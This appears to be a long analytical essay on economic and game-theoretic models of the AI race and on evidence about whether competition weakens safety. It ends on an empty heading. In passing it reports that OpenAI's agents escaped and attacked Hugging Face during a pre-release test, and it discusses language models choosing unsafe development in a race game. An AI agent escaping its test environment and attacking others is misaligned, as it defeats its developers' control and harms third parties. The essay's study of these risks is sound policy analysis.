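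When N players are equally careless, a player who becomes slightly more careless improves its chance of winning in proportion to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. The catastrophe is equally bad in both cases, so when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe, two rivals are more dangerous than five. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a losing team's carelessness harms nobody. When there are many teams, each expects to lose, so its carelessness is less likely to do harm.

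Which result applies depends on whether an AI can do great damage without having won the race. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a pre-release test, which fits Polborn's assumption better. Armstrong and colleagues' assumption would fit a superintelligence that could stop every later one from appearing.

### A rivalry formula without a catastrophe

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a country's security in a geopolitical contest as

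U = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ, a number above zero, measures how much the country minds its rival's strength. They assume that work on alignment slows the growth of capability. Any alignment beyond the bare minimum then lowers a country's security, so both countries cut it to the minimum.

Suppose each country reaches a capability of 100 without safety work and 90 with it. Safety work then lowers a country's security by 10 points, whatever its rival does and whatever the value of ψ, because a country's choice changes only its own capability. Both countries therefore skip safety work, and ψ determines whether they regret the result. At ψ = 2, each gets −100 if both skip safety work and −90 if both do it, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. At ψ = 0.5, each gets 50 if both skip it and 45 if both do it, so both prefer the race.

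Safety falls to the minimum here because the formula contains no cost for a catastrophe, not because of rivalry. Even a country with no rival would have no reason to spend anything on preventing one. Catalini and colleagues justify this omission by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a future one. Some governments may think this way, but Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, suggests that a government that feared losing control of its AI might behave differently. His one-shot game between the United States and China ends in mutual sabotage, but he finds that adding existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

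### When a moratorium serves both sides

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) included the harm from losing control and asked when self-interest alone would lead countries to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, each of two countries either pauses, which makes its AI completely safe, or races with a 15% risk of losing control. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and loss of control −C. The winner's advantage W runs from 0, if losing is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything. C can be as large as a country judges the harm to be.

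If both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, Δ is the leader's advantage in capability and σ is the uncertainty about the technology. Without any advantage, P is 50%. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of

B = (1 − s) / σ

where s is the safety level of a racing country, here 0.85. The boost multiplies the country's odds of winning by exp(B). If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and racing raises a country's chance in an even contest from 50% to 82%.

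Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Pausing is then the best reply to a rival that pauses if

C ≥ W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × Q − 1

and the best reply to a rival that races if

C ≥ sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × Q − 1

With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the two thresholds in an even contest are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, between the two they are in a stag hunt, and above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other. A large lead changes the pattern:

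| Cost of losing control (C) | Even contest | Leader has a 90% chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

The leader has little to gain from racing, but the follower can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Only the winner's carelessness can cause a catastrophe in this model, so the follower's gamble adds only a 5% risk of catastrophe. By contrast, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a follower that is not very capable does not use a risky technology until it has caught up. The follower gambles in Roussel and colleagues' model partly because they assume that cutting corners multiplies a country's odds of winning by the same factor however far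 behind it is. A country without enough chips would probably gain less from cutting corners.

A smaller prize makes a moratorium easier. If W is 0.7, the thresholds in an even contest fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2. The parameter σ measures how much luck, rather than speed, decides the winner. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but one country always wins in their equations.

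Their result is close to the philosophy teacher's once both use the same scale. In an even contest with W at 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5, so winning safely adds 0.5. At the lower threshold, losing control is a loss of about 2.1, or 4.2 times as much. With the same 15% risk, the philosophy teacher's formula requires a ratio of 5.7. That ratio is higher because a country that races alone in the philosophy teacher's model is sure to finish first, which makes racing more tempting.

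Roussel and colleagues assume that even if both countries pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, without any risk. This assumption makes pausing more attractive in the model than it would be in practice, where a moratorium would postpone the benefits and nobody could promise that the AI built afterward would be safe.

They argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments have founded since 2023. But the polls they describe are of Americans, while C in the model is the cost as each government sees it. President Trump's refusal to put "brakes" on AI is better evidence of how his government weighs the danger than a survey of voters is.

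### Why the results differ

The players in all these models are rational and want both to win and to survive. The models' conclusions differ mainly because of a few assumptions about what restraint achieves and whose mistakes matter.

| Model | Main result | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Catalini and colleagues | Safety falls to the minimum | A catastrophe costs the country nothing |
| Abraham and colleagues | Fear of losing can cause a prisoner's dilemma | Someone builds AGI even if nobody hurries |
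| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Even a modest risk can make the game a stag hunt | Nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause |
| Armstrong and colleagues | More rivals usually mean more danger | Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster |
| Polborn | Two rivals can be worse than many | Any player's carelessness can destroy everyone |
| Roussel and colleagues | A moratorium can serve both sides | A pause removes all the risk, and the benefits still arrive |

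The claim that countries are bound to race is therefore weaker than its supporters suggest. It holds if governments ignore the danger or consider it small compared with the prize. For a government that takes a 10% or 15% risk of losing control seriously, the main obstacle to cooperation is more often distrust. Distrust is still a serious obstacle, because in a stag hunt a government that expects its rival to race is right to race too, so mutual racing remains stable.

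### What a single choice leaves out

A country that chooses only once cannot learn anything before it decides. OpenAI changed its plans in 2026 after its own agents escaped, and a government could likewise raise its estimate of the danger after an accident. But in a one-shot model, the lead, the probability of a catastrophe and C all stay fixed. The models also leave out small steps, such as slowing down for a month, seeing whether the rival does the same and then deciding whether to continue. This would risk much less than committing permanently to restraint. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice between racing and pausing, in which a country keeps developing AI but puts more effort into safety.

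They also acknowledge that treating each country as one player leaves out domestic politics. An American president faces an election every four years and may prefer a quick success to a safer result under a successor.

These models also leave out retaliation. If the countries choose repeatedly, each can hold back as long as the other does and start racing if the other cheats. This threat can make restraint stable even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, if both countries care enough about the future and don't know which round will be the last. Abraham and colleagues stress that the threat works only if each country can detect the other's cheating. Detection also has to come in time, because a country that finds out after its rival has built a dominant AI can no longer retaliate.

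## Models in which danger builds as the race goes on

When countries choose only once, a catastrophe is a single draw in a lottery. In a real race the danger lasts as long as developers keep going. Economists describe it with a hazard rate, the chance that a catastrophe happens in the next month if none has happened so far. If the monthly rates add up to H, the chance of a catastrophe over the whole period is

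1 − exp(−H)

At 1% a month, H is 0.12 after a year, and the chance of a catastrophe is about 11%. After five years, that chance is 45%.

When developers share a hazard, each one adds to the risk they all face. Suppose three laboratories each add a 1% chance of catastrophe per month. The chance of a catastrophe within a year is then about 30%. If one laboratory stops for that year, the chance falls to about 21% for all three, but only that laboratory loses a year of development.

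### Why a country might deploy AI that it expects to do harm

Investors who face great uncertainty usually do well to wait. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, asks why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge that AGI could cause a global catastrophe. In Tan's model, either country can deploy AGI at any time, and the first to do so ends the race. The more years t they have spent on safety research, the likelier the AGI is to be safe:

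p = 1 − exp(−λt)

Here λ is the speed at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.23 a year, AGI has a 50% chance of being safe after three years and a 75% chance after six.

The country that deploys first pays an investment cost I. If the AGI is safe, that country wins the whole prize V. If it is unsafe, both countries suffer a loss D. On average a country gets:

- pV − (1 − p)D − I if it goes first
- −(1 − p)D if its rival goes first

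If V is 80, D is 100, I is 10 and p is 50%, going first is worth −20 and following is worth −50. Both countries would be better off if neither deployed AGI, but if each expects the other to deploy it at any moment, each tries to deploy it first. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Tan points out that nobody in a normal market would build a product with a 50% chance of exploding.

The "suicide region" is the range of prizes for which a country deploys an AGI that it expects to do more harm than good. Going first is better for the country than following once the prize, V, exceeds I/p, which is 20 in the example. Going first is better than doing nothing only once V exceeds (I + (1 − p)D)/p, which is 120, so the region runs from 20 to 120. If the loss from a catastrophe, D, doubles, the upper limit rises to 220, but the lower limit stays at 20 because a country suffers the loss whoever goes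 first. Nuclear deterrence works differently, since a country that does not attack can expect to survive, and a more destructive war gives it more reason to hold back.

A country that thinks it is the safer developer has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes that its own AGI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 40%. By going first, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points, which is worth 20 when D is 100. That is more than the investment of 10, so the country would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from deploying one. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and finds this reasoning in statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

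Tan also predicts that a smaller disaster would not slow the race, because it would only raise the players' estimate of D. The Hugging Face incident is a partial test of this prediction. OpenAI paused its training, which the model does not predict, but Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

The weak point in Tan's argument is the comparison that makes D cancel out, between going first and watching the rival go first at the same moment and with the same risk. If one country waits, its rival may wait too, giving both time to learn more about safety. In the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues, a large enough harm favours cooperation, because acceleration adds to that harm. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring showed a rival to be far from AGI, the leader could go back to weighing harms against benefits. But a country that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its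 own. The suicide region therefore describes the last weeks of a close race better than the years before.

The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies, too, may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good. A catastrophe would also hit a firm that had dropped out, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

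Tan's remedies change the payoffs. A developer could post collateral, which it would lose if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. To make the developer as cautious as both countries together would want, the collateral would have to be twice D, which in the example is 200, for a prize of 80. Tan concedes that no company or state could afford this for a global catastrophe, though smaller sums would still help. The countries could also agree to share the prize, and in the example the follower would need about 45% of it. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to speed up safety research. If it worked, p would rise until AGI was worth deploying despite its dangers.

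### Keeping pace with safety

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Amodei agreed. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask why a shared wish to pause is not enough to bring one about. In their model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop for good. Once both have stopped, the danger ends, but they keep earning profits from what they have built.

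Suppose another month of progress would permanently raise a firm's profits by 2% if its rival stood still. The firm wants to continue while the risk of catastrophe is below 2% a month and to stop once it is higher. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because the first to stop knows the other will follow. If they take too long to find out, both may race forever, which makes a catastrophe certain eventually.

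Trust also affects whether firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm suspect that its rival will never stop, much as some Americans believe that China will race whatever happens. They consider a case in which each firm would stop at once if it knew that the other would too. When trust is low, the firms race until catastrophe in every equilibrium. When it is moderate, they may either stop immediately or race until catastrophe. When it is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very rarely race forever. Better monitoring can backfire at moderate levels of trust, since a firm that expects to learn quickly that its rival has stopped may prefer to let the rival stop first. Very fast monitoring removes this problem.

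In a follow-up in September, the two economists let the firms choose their speed, up to a maximum of 1. Safety research makes AI safe up to a certain level of capability, and this level rises at speed g. There is no danger unless a firm goes above this level, in which case both firms face the hazard. Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g.

Take two firms that start side by side at the safe level, and let the hazard above it be a constant h per year. The discount rate is 0.10, so a firm values profit a year from now about 10% less than profit today. If both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of 0.06 a year. If both pace and g is 0.5, profits grow half as fast. For each unit of current yearly profit, a firm can then expect:

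- 1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3 from joint pacing
- 1 / (0.10 − 0.06 + h) from joint racing

Joint racing is worth 16.7 at a hazard of 0.02 and 12.5 at 0.04. It is worth the same as joint pacing at 0.03, and less at any higher hazard.

That alone does not make pacing an equilibrium, because a firm might do better by racing while its rival paces. Suppose a firm's own racing adds 0.12 a year to its profit growth, and its rival's racing subtracts 0.06. At a hazard of 0.04, the firm would get 14.3 if both paced and 20 if it raced while its rival kept pacing. If the rival responded at once by racing too, the firm would get only 12.5. Joint pacing is therefore stable when each firm can see what the other is doing and would immediately match a decision to race.

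With prompt responses, the outcome depends on the hazard. Let a be the growth that a firm gains from its own racing (0.12) and b the growth that it loses to its rival's (0.06):

| Yearly hazard above the safe level | In the example | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Below 0.03 | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | 0.03 to 0.06 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Above 0.06 | Only pacing |

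In the middle range, the firms are in a stag hunt. A firm that slowed down while its rival kept racing would lose ground and gain only a short period of safety. Above the upper limit, the hazard is so high that a firm gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by pacing. If g were 0.8, the limits would fall to 0.012 and 0.024. But the firms also need to start pacing early enough. If capability is already far above the safe level, a leader may prefer to keep racing indefinitely, because pacing would mean giving up a lot of profit and still being in danger until safety caught up.

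Hidden capabilities make pacing harder because a firm can race in secret before its rival responds. Suppose firms see each other's models only at release, a fixed time after development. If that delay is six months and g is 0.5, a firm that cheats gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. The rival starts racing once it notices, but it cannot catch up because neither firm can exceed the maximum speed.

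Joint pacing can survive much more secrecy when the danger is greater. With the numbers above and a hazard of 0.04, pacing remains an equilibrium with delays of up to about 5.4 years. At a hazard of 0.031, the limit is a little under six months. Above 0.06, pacing survives any delay, although joint racing is then possible too. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the danger only slightly outweighs the profits from racing. Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's have done, could shorten the delay by reporting on models before release.

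### What a month of delay is worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition speeds up a race between three laboratories. The model covers a "takeoff" from AI that can do all machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its compute for safety research and decides how to divide the rest between serving customers and making its models more capable.

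A powerful model is dangerous for as long as it is in use, and training a stronger one is dangerous because nobody yet knows its properties. A year of safety research cuts both hazards by about 64% at every later stage. Slowing down gives researchers more time before each dangerous step, but it also prolongs the use of imperfectly understood models. Gan calls the net reduction in hazard from one more month of delay the value of a month. If that value is 1%, the month lowers H by 0.01.

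A developer accepts a month's delay only if its value exceeds a certain threshold. When a common rule delays all three laboratories equally, none falls behind the others, and the only cost is that profits arrive later. Gan sets this cost at 0.25% a month, so together the laboratories would accept any delay worth more than that.

A laboratory that decides for itself applies a much higher hurdle. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own research creates, since the other two thirds of the loss would fall on its rivals. Delay also lowers its chance of winning the prize for leading the market. With N laboratories, the hurdle is

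N × r + k × (N − 1) × s

where r is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and s is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. Gan uses 0.25% for r, 7.5% for k and one half for s. With three laboratories, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule. At this value of k, a laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, up from 33% when all three are level.

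| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The top row is an assumption, and the other three rows are the results. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on capability research, and chose k to make them do so. The full common rule nearly stops capability research and makes the takeoff last almost six years. A government is more likely to consider a delay of at most a year, which leaves the risk at nearly one half.

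The results depend heavily on the assumed risk of racing. If that risk is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a gain of 21 percentage points instead of 69. If it is below about 12%, no value of k makes the laboratories behave as Gan assumes, because impatience and the shared hazard alone would make them race faster than that. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff, which should raise the risk, but a reader who accepts a similar figure cannot rely on the table.

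The case for delay also depends on how much safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, another month of delay would have negative value, because it would only prolong the danger from existing models. Even a rule common to all the laboratories would then not slow them down. Gan has no direct measurement of this learning and derives it from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%.

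### Restraint, audits and open research

In Gan's model, if one laboratory adopts the pace of the common rule on its own, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in the chance of catastrophe that a rule for all three laboratories would bring. Its two rivals cut capability research from 50% of their compute to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%.

The University of Chicago article gives a more hopeful account, in which competitors should slow down too if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, and all of them may end up better off. In both models rivals can respond to restraint, but the article does not estimate how much. In Gan's model the response to a small slowdown depends on the prize. With three laboratories, rivals slow down if the prize is more than three times what each laboratory would keep without winning it, and they speed up if it is smaller,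 so a company that hopes to lead by example would need to know which case it is in.

Audits can reduce the risk without slowing anyone. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six companies promised safety controls and audits but did not limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from arriving early. If audits led every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety, the racing laboratories would also raise capability research to the remaining 75%, leaving none for customers, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. With the same spending on safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4.1%.

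Better safety methods would have a similar side effect, because laboratories would respond by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% at the old speed but only to 66% at the new one. Gan does not directly model how well audits work, so the result is no reason to skip them.

Open research slows the race more than either of these. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, none could get ahead, so there would be no reward for speed. Each laboratory would also have to take into account all the danger it created, because its research would advance all the others. In the model, the laboratories then slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to.

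Real publication falls well short of this. A laboratory that publishes after six months keeps a six-month head start, and one that holds back part of its research again has a private reason to hurry. Foreign rivals can also read the findings, which Gan's model leaves out. In the model, misaligned AI causes the catastrophe, so the result does not cover criminals' use of published methods or AI models and is a poor argument for releasing the weights of a dangerous AI.

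### From companies to countries

The players in Tan's model are states, and Fudenberg and Koh mention that *Racing to Ruin* may also apply to the United States and China. Countries, like companies, share the hazard and need to see what their rivals are doing.

Two companies can both grow richer as AI improves, while governments care more about being stronger than their rival. In the September model, b, the growth a player loses to its rival's racing, is therefore closer to a for governments. If b rises from 0.06 to 0.11 in the example, joint pacing beats joint racing once the hazard reaches 0.005 instead of 0.03. The upper limit stays at 0.06. Hostile states would thus agree more often that a race was bad for both, but racing would be just as hard to leave once each expected the other to race.

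Gan's figures of 33 times and 69 months do not apply to countries, since they depend on a commercial prize and a company's discount rate. The common rule in its simple form does not apply either, because no authority could impose it on both the United States and China or collect Tan's collateral from them. Open research could in principle remove the race between countries as well, if both published everything at once, but the United States would have to give up its technical lead. To model countries, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds knowledge that leaks from the leader to the follower, secret advances and the cost of monitoring.

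The September model has a related problem. Its two firms are equally fast, and pacing requires the leader to hold back while the other races, until they are level. A company might accept that if the danger were great enough, but American politicians who want to stay ahead of China probably would not. The United States also has at least seven times China's compute, so it has less reason than either firm to think its rival will inevitably catch up.

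## Whether competition lowers safety in practice

Most formal models predict that developers take more risks when they fear a rival. Nobody can test this directly, because it would require comparing similar AI companies or countries with and without rivals. The evidence therefore comes from small experiments, role-playing exercises and accounts from inside companies. It often doesn't show whether an American company is hurrying because of a domestic rival such as Google or a Chinese one such as DeepSeek.

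### A race for two pounds

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid people to play rival technology companies online, in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe took a company one step forward and Unsafe one and a half. Each round also paid a small sum in the game's currency:

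| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. But the winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was

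maximum risk × share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time ran a 30% risk. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished, with 97, 104 and 139 in the three groups.

After the first round, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had announced in advance that they expected people to be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that they expected a person's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, to influence how much risk that person took in the race. The data supported neither prediction. The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret because the researchers added that group later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the group with a 60% maximum risk.

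The payoffs explain much of this behaviour. Unsafe pays 1.4 units more than Safe in every round, whatever the rival does, but the prize matters far more. In a nine-round race, a player can expect to earn:

| Maximum risk | If both always choose Safe | If both always choose Unsafe | By choosing Unsafe once against a rival who never does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
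| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, both players do slightly better in a reckless race than in a careful one. At 60% and 90%, a reckless race is ruinous for both, but a single Unsafe move against a careful rival still wins the whole prize at little risk. This may be why raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference. The game also has no shared hazard, since carelessness can harm only the careless player, and only if that player wins.

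When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that players seemed to copy their rivals. After a player chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. In the analysis they had planned in advance, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others, the ratio was only 1.3 and could be due to chance.

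The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless, as the title claims, is even weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a larger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. Leads are also hard to interpret in this game, because a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival.

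Every participant had a rival, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been more careful without one. Testing that would require a group that developed the technology alone for a fixed reward.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. They compared 60 sequences of moves from each model with those of the 340 people. Over the first five rounds, the shares of Unsafe choices were:

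| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

All the players faced the same payoffs, so the payoffs alone do not determine how much risk a player takes. The averages also don't show how differently they played. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. People varied much more, and at every level of risk some were very careful and others very reckless.

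Instructions could change the models' behaviour more than anything in the game did. When the researchers described a model's company executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company let AI agents decide how fast to develop a product, the wording of the agents' instructions might matter more than the competition.

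The researchers also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84%, 87% and 84% of the time, so neither model's rate rose steadily as rivals were added. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races can't settle the theoretical dispute over whether more rivals mean more danger.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the result of a move correctly only 22% of the time. When they presented the same game as different stories, the model chose Unsafe anywhere from never to about a third of the time. Its moves are probably better evidence of how the prompt affects the model than of how competition affects safety.

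### War games

Role-playing exercises use people with relevant experience and give them more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, the companies usually end up racing one another, "emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally". Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes go to war to stop the leader from deploying its AI.

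TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. The moderator's ruling is a reasonable guess about how Beijing would respond, but it isn't evidence.

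RAND's exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), concerned only the rivalry with China. Participants advised an imaginary American president after intelligence agencies reported that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Across six runs, participants often recommended investing in AI companies and loosening energy regulation, and they also discussed giving the companies access to classified data.

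Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold China's back. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who believed the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures.

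The same Chinese programme made some people want to hurry and others want to negotiate. But China's crash programme was a premise of the scenario, and whether China has actually started one is one of the main disputes about the real race. There was also no version of the scenario without a Chinese programme, so nobody can tell how much of the haste was due to China.

Intelligence Rising has similar limits. Its designers set out to study AI races, so it is not surprising that players often race. Players also have only a few hours to make decisions that would take governments months, and they face no real consequences if their country is destroyed in the game. The exercises are useful for discovering how a race could go wrong, but not for estimating how likely that is.

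### What companies have done

The most direct evidence about companies is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its safety testing. Eight people familiar with the matter said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, that the tests had become less thorough, and that OpenAI was spending less time and fewer resources on reducing the risks (summarized by Investing.com in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). By comparison, GPT-4 had gone through six months of testing (The Decoder, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*). One current tester called the new approach "reckless" (quoted in City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

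Competition among American companies explains OpenAI's record on safety better than competition with China does. The Decoder and City AM both name Google, Meta and xAI, all American, as the competitors OpenAI was trying to keep up with. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) instead points to developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek, which is plausible because DeepSeek had released its reasoning model three months earlier. But complaints about safety at OpenAI predate that release. Jan Leike, who led the company's alignment work, left in 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about safety, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*.

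If OpenAI shortened its tests mainly to keep up with other American companies, an American rule requiring all of them to test for longer would remove much of that pressure, whatever China did.

Still, the report does not prove that competition was the cause. Testers may know how much time they got without knowing why. Even a company with no competitors would want to sell a finished product, and investors may be impatient for revenue. Automation can also make tests faster without making them worse, though that would not explain why insiders found them less thorough.

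Companies also time their announcements with competitors in mind. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted to upstage Google, but doesn't show that it skipped any tests. A fixed date becomes dangerous when a company refuses to move it after a test finds a problem.

OpenAI and other companies have sometimes held back models. Anthropic had trained a first version of Claude by the spring of 2022, but used it for safety research and did not release it until March 2023. By then ChatGPT was on the market, and Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic could wait while it had a lead, but its competitors' progress influenced how long it waited. In 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview, giving it only to selected partners.

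OpenAI paused training twice and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 when competition was at least as intense as it had been in April 2025, but by then its own agents had escaped and attacked another company. Competition may therefore weaken precautions most while the danger is still hypothetical, because a test that finds nothing looks like wasted time. Once an agent has escaped, a company has its own reasons to stop. If so, companies will tend to slow down after an accident rather than before one.

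The effect of competition on safety is harder to judge in China, because few leading laboratories there had published safety test results by 2025. Those that had not may have been rushing to catch up, but they may also have kept their results private or faced little pressure at home to test.

### Races without a rival

Companies can usually buy and try their competitors' products, but governments often have to guess what a rival is building, and they have been badly wrong before.

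The United States launched the Manhattan Project in 1942, largely out of fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. German officials decided that same year not to attempt one on an industrial scale. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat soon left the project because he had joined only to deter Germany, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

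Inertia was only part of the reason the government continued the Manhattan Project, since it was also still at war with Japan. But the project had already built factories and made military plans that no longer depended on Germany. American AI companies likewise have customers and investors who would want better models even if China stopped developing them.

Americans feared a "missile gap", a Soviet lead that did not exist. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, American officials predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated, with the help of satellite photographs, that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still went on to deploy 1,000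 Minuteman missiles.

The Soviet Union then built up its own force, and by about 1970 it had more missiles than the United States. It had other reasons, including its humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis, but the American build-up added one more. Rendall and colleagues see a similar danger in AI, where talk of a race may make China feel that it has to race, even if it is not racing now.

Governments can also underestimate a rival. In 1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most probably need until 1953 to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested their first one in August 1949.

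## Slowing China instead of speeding up

Spies helped the Soviet Union get its bomb early. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, gave Moscow the design, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy of an American one. A country that wants to stay ahead therefore has to consider what its rival can steal as well as its own speed.

Slowing China can also give the United States more time to be cautious. If the United States is six months ahead and its measures against China add three months to that lead, it could pause development for seven months instead of four and still be two months ahead. Speeding up might lengthen the lead just as much, but it would bring dangerous AI sooner.

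### Chips, outputs and weights

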